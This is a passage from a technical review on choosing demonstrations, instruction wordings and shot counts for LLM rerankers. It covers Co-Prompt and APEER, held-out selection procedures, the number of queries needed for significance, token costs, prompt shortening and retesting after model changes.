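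For a single input, $r$ ranks the candidates in the same order as $u$, because $u_0$ is the same for all of them. DemoRank's training uses only that order, so switching to $r$ would not change its choices. The sign of $r$ could still be useful, since a negative value for every candidate means that the zero-shot prompt is better. A reranker would have to choose between zero-shot and few-shot prompts once per query, because mixing their scores in one list could introduce a label bias that differs between passages.

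Other work also suggests that selecting demonstrations is not always worth the computation. *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language Model* (2025) reports that only a minority of candidates improve the result. *When Reranking Hurts* (2026) reorders the candidates only when the model's first answer shows high uncertainty, and on translation and language-understanding tasks this matches the quality of always reordering them. A similar check could let DemoRank skip much of its computation on easy queries.

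Several methods choose demonstrations as a set. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that this can matter for complex tasks because each example may be relevant on its own while the set still lacks a needed step. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) trains a small model to predict the value of a combination. It uses beam search to keep the four best partial lists at each step, whereas DemoRank's greedy search keeps one, so it is less likely to discard a good combination early. Choosing three examples from 50 would take up to 50 + 4 × 49 + 4 × 48 = 438 scorings, but each takes little compute because the model is small.

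There are also newer variants of difficulty-based selection. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) retrieves questions that the model tends to get wrong and uses them to find better correct examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) looks for a large fixed set of demonstrations whose combined training gradient matches that of the whole dataset, and beats random selection across nine datasets. A single hard example can have a large gradient that points in an unusual direction, and matching the overall gradient avoids that problem.

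*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes a rule that runs almost opposite to Drozdov and colleagues'. It looks for the demonstrations $c$ that make the new input $x$ easiest for the model to predict, by minimising

$$H(x\mid c)=H(x,c)-H(c)$$

where $H$ is the model's average surprise at a text. The rule needs new model runs for every input, whereas difficulty needs one pass over the training data. It may also suit ranking poorly, because making the user's query equally more predictable from every passage leaves the order unchanged. A good ranking example has to widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant passages.

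For relevance labelling, the best examples may be passages already judged for the same query. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study that compared seven selection strategies on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and recommended using many examples from the same query. A search engine rarely has judged passages for a new query, so this advice suits building test collections better than live ranking. Where such judgements exist, a model can also turn them into a written description of what counts as relevant. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* found this strongly competitive with showing the judged documents. The model writes the description once per query, and later prompts are shorter than they would be with the full judged documents.

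## Choosing the wording and the number of examples for a given system

After settling on a rule for choosing demonstrations, a developer still has to choose the wording of the instruction and the number of demonstrations. No prompt in Sun and colleagues' grid was best in every case, so a developer has to make both choices for a particular model and collection. Two published methods search for ranking instructions automatically, one for query likelihood and one for listwise prompts.

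### Building an instruction token by token

Cho, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Prompt Optimization via Constrained Generation for Zero-shot Re-ranker*, describe Co-Prompt, which writes an instruction for query-likelihood scoring. One language model, the generator, proposes tokens. The reranker itself then measures how probable each extended instruction makes real queries, given passages that answer them:

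$$P(\rho_t\mid D,\rho_{1:t-1})\propto P_{\text{rerank}}(D_s\mid\rho_{1:t})\;P_{\text{gen}}(\rho_t\mid\rho_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\rho_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the instruction, and $D_s$ is a sample of queries paired with relevant passages. The search runs as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed word, "Please".
2. The generator lists likely next tokens for each unfinished instruction.
3. The reranker scores each extended instruction by the average likelihood of the sampled queries.
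4. The program keeps the ten best instructions and repeats from step 2, up to a length of ten tokens.

This is beam search with ten candidates at each step.

Cho and colleagues compared the results with those from the hand-written prompt "Please write a question based on this passage". The table shows the percentage of queries with a relevant passage in the top 20 after reranking BM25's results. Both models are open and have about 3 billion parameters.

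| Reranker | Test set | No instruction | Hand-written | Co-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | Natural Questions | 70.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | MS MARCO | 50.4 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| T0-3B | Natural Questions | 73.1 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| T0-3B | MS MARCO | 53.2 | 60.6 | 61.9 |

With OPT, Co-Prompt won all eight comparisons (two test sets, two first-stage methods, and the top 20 or top 100), by 1.9 points on average. With T0 it won three, lost four and tied one, so the paper's claim of gains in all scenarios is too strong. Cho and colleagues suggest that Co-Prompt does less well with T0 because T0 needs a separate generator, GPT-2. Unlike OPT, T0 was also trained to follow human-written instructions, so the hand-written prompt may have left it less room to improve.

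The instructions selected by the search are readable but strange. For Natural Questions, OPT's best one beginning with "Please" was "Please post your question again when its not just about". The search produces such text because it favors anything that makes the queries likely. It doesn't use irrelevant passages, so an instruction that raises every passage's score equally scores higher in the search but leaves the ranking unchanged. Scoring candidates by nDCG would avoid this but require ranking whole lists during the search.

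Cho and colleagues ran a separate search for each model and dataset, so these results don't show whether an instruction carries over to another.

### Rewriting a prompt from feedback

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *APEER*, do score candidates by nDCG, and they start from a good prompt, the listwise one from RankGPT. Their training data are 100 MS MARCO queries, each with 20 shuffled passages. Up to ten of these are relevant, and the rest are the irrelevant passages that BM25 ranks highest. The program keeps a list of good prompts, which starts with RankGPT's, and a list of bad ones. Each round has five steps:

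1. The model ranks a batch of training queries with the best prompt so far.
2. The same model reads the prompt, its own rankings and the correct ones, and writes criticisms such as "lack of specificity".
3. It rewrites the prompt to meet the criticisms.
4. It reads the new prompt beside some of the best and worst earlier prompts, and writes another version that leans towards the good ones.
5. The program measures both new prompts. Each joins the good list if it beats RankGPT's prompt, and the bad list otherwise.

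In one printed example, the instruction begins with a request to rank by relevance but ends with a request for "in-depth and accurate insights on the topic of the query". This changes the standard of relevance and could push a short correct answer below a long one.

The table compares nDCG@10 for the RankGPT prompt and the APEER prompt, with BM25's top 100 passages as input.

| Model | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Mean of eight BEIR tasks |
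|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.749 → 0.762 | 0.701 → 0.708 | 0.541 → 0.552 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.719 → 0.730 | 0.674 → 0.690 | 0.463 → 0.516 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.728 → 0.751 | 0.688 → 0.698 | 0.523 → 0.541 |

The BEIR results are the best evidence because the search used only MS MARCO queries. The APEER prompt scored highest on all ten test sets with all three models. Simply asking the model to paraphrase RankGPT's prompt lowered the BEIR mean by 0.001 to 0.006.

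Llama 3 seems to have gained so much from APEER's prompt because RankGPT's prompt suited it badly. On SciFact, it scored 0.607 with RankGPT's prompt and 0.672 with APEER's, both below BM25's 0.679. GPT-4 and Qwen2 did not have this problem on SciFact and gained much less overall.

The prompts also carried over to other models. Qwen2's prompt raised Llama 3's BEIR mean from 0.463 to 0.507, about four fifths of the gain from Llama 3's own prompt. GPT-4's prompt raised GPT-3.5's mean from 0.494 to 0.515. In both cases, the model receiving the prompt had scored lower than the other model with the original prompt, so this is probably the easier direction for transfer. Jin and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they used the same 100 queries to write prompts and to pick the winner. Reusing the queries could have led them to a somewhat worse prompt, but it does not inflate the test scores.

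Later work has applied the same idea to prompts that prepare a ranker's input. *Lean Finder V2* (2026), a search tool for a library of formal mathematics, tunes the prompt that rewrites the user's query, and scores each version by how high the retriever then ranks the right item. *Automating Personalization* (2025) tunes the prompt that summarises a user's tastes for a recommendation reranker.

### Optimised prompts against plain ones

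Outside ranking, recent comparisons are less favourable to automatic optimisation. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on six sets of 200 questions, from arithmetic to fact checking. The zero-shot prompt averaged 74.5%, slightly more than the 74.0% to 74.3% averaged by an optimiser that revised the prompt in response to errors. A fixed block of 200 examples reached 77.8%, and five examples chosen from a pool of 300 for their similarity to the question reached 78.3% with a far shorter prompt. The optimiser ran for only three rounds and used a small model to write its revisions, so a stronger set-up might do better.

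Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best configurations on each set. On elementary mathematics, five retrieved examples led to 23 more correct answers out of 200 than the zero-shot prompt (66.0% against 54.5%), and they did not test that difference for significance. Their result therefore shows that the leading methods are hard to separate, but not that examples were useless.

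In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt optimisers on eight models and measured accuracy on 559 unseen chess puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser improved GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that only adds solved examples cut its accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. Zero-shot prompting is therefore worth including as a candidate in any search.

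### A selection procedure with held-out queries

The best of many prompts looks better than it is on the queries that picked it, as the analysis of Sun and colleagues' grid showed. Reporting the winner's score on other queries removes this bias. For a developer with 1,000 judged queries, the procedure could be:

1. Fix everything except the prompt: the model version, the first-stage method, the length of the list and the way the program reads the answer.
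2. Split the queries at random into 200 for choosing and 800 for reporting. Draw demonstrations from neither group.
3. List the candidates in advance, for example four wordings, each with zero, one and three demonstrations. Include at least two different sets of demonstrations for each count, so that an unlucky set does not condemn the count.
4. Discard prompts that give unusable answers, then rank the rest by mean nDCG@10 on the 200 queries. Among prompts that are nearly tied, take the shortest.
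5. Freeze the winner. Run it and the current prompt once on the 800 queries, and report the difference with its confidence interval.

The set of queries used to choose a prompt can be small, because picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal prompts lowers ranking quality only a little. Showing that a small gain is real takes many more queries.

Wording and shot count need testing together because one can compensate for the other. In an invented example, wording A scores 0.66 without a demonstration and 0.69 with one, while wording B scores 0.70 without and 0.68 with. A developer who starts from A and tests the demonstration first will keep it, then find that B is worse with a demonstration, and settle on 0.69. Testing all four combinations would show that B without a demonstration scores highest. Something similar may explain the results of Jedidi and colleagues, where a different zero-shot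 wording matched part of the gain from ten examples.

*Decision Models as Rerankers* applied this kind of split to six wordings of a multiple-choice ranking question on seven test sets, using half of each set's queries to choose the wording and the other half to measure it. For Perplexity Decider v1.2, the chosen wording asked which passage "a domain expert" would pick. It scored 0.009 higher than the plain question, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.016. For the smaller Flash version, a different wording was chosen, and its gain of 0.008 had an interval that included zero.

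### How many queries a test needs

Two prompts that rank the same queries share the easy and the hard ones, so the right quantity to analyse is the difference on each query. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the mean difference as

$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-query differences and $n$ is the number of queries. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability (the test's power), at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

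$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma_d$ is 0.10, an illustrative value, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 784 queries. With the 43 queries of TREC 2019, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 2.8 × 0.10 / √43, or about 0.043. With the 97 queries of both TREC sets together, it is about 0.028.

The table applies the formula to results from earlier sections, again with $\sigma_d$ = 0.10.

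| Comparison | Change in nDCG@10 | Queries tested | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, pairwise, TREC 2020: no example → one similar example | +0.070 | 54 | 16 |
| Zephyr, pairwise, TREC 2019: the same | +0.037 | 43 | 58 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, TREC 2020: no demonstration → one random | +0.025 | 54 | 126 |
| GPT-4, TREC 2019: RankGPT prompt → APEER prompt | +0.013 | 43 | 464 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, TREC 2020: one hard demonstration → four | −0.011 | 54 | 648 |
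| Flan-T5-XL, TREC 2019: no demonstration → three random | +0.005 | 43 | 3,136 |

Only the first comparison had enough queries. Most published differences between one demonstration and several are far too small for these test sets to confirm or rule out. A small difference is more convincing when it recurs across many test sets, so APEER's ten wins out of ten with each model are stronger evidence than its gain on TREC 2019 alone.

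Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 43 queries, an observed difference must exceed 0.030 to be significant. If the true gain is 0.01, the test reaches significance about one time in ten, and any significant gain it finds is at least three times the true gain.

$\sigma_d$ depends on the change and the collection. The intervals in *Decision Models as Rerankers* imply a value of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 for rewording, assuming $\sigma_d$ was the same on all seven sets. For shuffling the candidates with a newer model, the same paper's results imply about 0.07 on TREC 2019 and 0.19 on SciFact. Most SciFact queries have a single relevant document, and moving it from rank 1 to rank 2 cuts the score from 1 to 0.63. A developer can estimate $\sigma_d$ from the 200 choosing queries before deciding how many more to judge.

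Other retrieval research reports the same shortage of queries. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) compared 66 pairs of systems and found that, with 100 queries, tests on two versions of nDCG had a median power of only 0.21 and 0.23. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) found that tests had almost no power with few queries, and it recommends methods that stay usable when a study compares many systems. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, did best in that study.

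### Averaging over prompts and document orders

Instead of betting on one wording, a system can rank with several and average the scores. Suppose passage X gets logit gaps of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 under three wordings, and passage Y gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The second wording alone would put Y first, but the averages are 0.83 and 0.70, so X wins. If the wordings' errors on a passage have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, averaging $m$ of them leaves an error variance of

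$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four wordings reduces the variance by 37.5%, and no number of wordings can reduce it by more than half. The compute required grows in proportion to $m$. Wordings with more widely spread scores dominate the average unless the program rescales the scores first. Direct evidence on averaging differently worded ranking prompts is scarce, so a developer should treat the average as one more candidate in the selection procedure.

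Averaging over document orders has better support, since pairwise ranking compares each pair in both orders and *Found in the Middle* merges rankings of shuffled lists. But the initial order carries information. Perplexity Decider v1.3, given up to 100 candidates in one multiple-choice question, scored a mean nDCG@10 of 0.538 with the candidates in first-stage order and 0.520 with a random order. On SciFact, the random order lowered the score of its predecessor, v1.2, from 0.787 to 0.657, below BM25. Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. For a model that relies on the initial order, averaging over random ones could lose BM25's contribution, and a developer would have to check whether the merged ranking recovers it.

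Running each query several times can also make a measurement more precise without changing the system. For models that sample their answers at random, Miller splits the variance of the mean score into a part from the choice of queries and a part from the sampling. Running each query $K$ times divides only the sampling part by $K$. In his example with right-or-wrong answers, two runs per query cut the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Rankers that read token probabilities have little sampling noise, so extra queries help them more than extra runs.

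### A different number of examples for each query

Drozdov and colleagues found some queries on which every demonstration helped and others on which every demonstration hurt, so a fixed number of examples may be wrong for many queries. Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2024), in *One size doesn't fit all*, choose the number separately for each input. They try zero, one, two and more similar examples on each training input, record which counts lead to a correct answer, and train a classifier to predict those counts for new inputs. On text classification, this beat a fixed number by up to 17%. *In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes a variant that learns the count that gives the most confident correct answer.

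In ranking, the classifier's training label would be each query's nDCG@10 at each number of examples, and all of a query's passages would get the same number. Picking the best number for each query after seeing the scores overstates the possible gain. Suppose four numbers of examples are equally good on average, and a query's score varies between them by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. Picking the best of the four for each query would raise the mean by about 0.05, but no classifier could predict any of that gain.

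The best number of examples also varies between models and tasks when prompts contain hundreds of them. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512.

### The cost in tokens, and shorter prompts

Each demonstration adds tokens to every prompt, and some reranking methods send hundreds of prompts per query. The next table gives estimated input tokens per query for reranking 100 MS MARCO passages, using the average lengths given earlier and a 30-token instruction.

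| Format | Prompts per query | Tokens, zero-shot | Added by one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 100 | 11,100 | 8,100 |
| Pairwise, heap sort | 480 | 88,300 | 73,900 |
| Setwise, heap sort, four passages | 130 | 42,900 | 39,000 |
| Listwise, windows of 20 | 9 | 13,500 | 13,200 |

One example nearly doubles the input in most formats. At $0.02 per million tokens, the price of Perplexity Decider v1.2, a pairwise example adds about $1.50 per thousand queries and a pointwise one about $0.16. Real prompts are often longer than these estimates assume. On TREC 2019, *Decision Models as Rerankers* measured 20,138 tokens per query with one question per passage and 9,966 with all the passages in a single question. Reusing the computation for shared examples can save much of the cost they add, but not if the examples differ from passage to passage.

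One can also shorten the examples. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, did this with delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. The program cuts the prompt into pieces and checks whether one piece alone, or the prompt without one piece, still produces the right output. If so, it continues with the shorter prompt. If not, it cuts the prompt into smaller pieces. It stops when it can remove nothing more.

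Researchers applied a prompt-shortening method to a 1,749-character prompt with worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the method removed 65% of the characters on average. It tended to keep the labels and formulas, and mostly removed explanatory prose and notes on how the examples related to each other. When the researchers ran each shortened prompt ten times with random sampling turned off, four of the six models matched the full prompt's output every time.

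The shortened prompts only had to work on two inputs, so it would be easy to remove something that matters for other inputs. Shortening a ranking prompt is harder still, because each cut would be checked with a noisy nDCG@10 score instead of an exact match. A program that accepts every cut that lowers nDCG@10 by less than 0.005 could lose nearly 0.05 in ten cuts. The final prompt should therefore be compared with the original on held-out queries, like any other candidate.

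### Testing again when the model changes

A prompt tuned for one model may not suit its successor. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that providers withdraw models, forcing a change roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes moving an enterprise search application to newer models, cites OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. The guide warns that prompts tuned for other models "may not immediately work with this model" because it follows instructions more literally and infers less.

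Prompts tuned for one model have mixed results on others. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it on the others. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two changed nothing. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and found that they usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases did worse than the starting prompt. Shortened prompts transfer less reliably. Of the 30 transfers that Alfageeh and colleagues tried without random sampling, eight gave no usable output, and the prompt that Qwen2.5-32B had shortened failed on every other model.

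In ranking, APEER's prompts transferred well, but the best format can change even between versions of one model. Perplexity replaced Decider v1.2 with v1.3 in November 2026, about four weeks after v1.2's release. Averaged over the test sets in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, v1.2 ranked slightly better with one question per passage (0.540 against 0.534), while v1.3 ranked slightly better with the cheaper format, one multiple-choice question (0.538 against 0.532).

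When the model changes, a developer should rerun the whole shortlist from the selection procedure, including the zero-shot prompts, not only the previous winner. Recording the exact model version with each result makes it possible to tell whether a score changed because of a model update or because the queries changed. Once a developer keeps or drops a prompt because of its score on the reporting queries, those queries become part of the choosing set, so a system that changes models every year needs a supply of newly judged queries.
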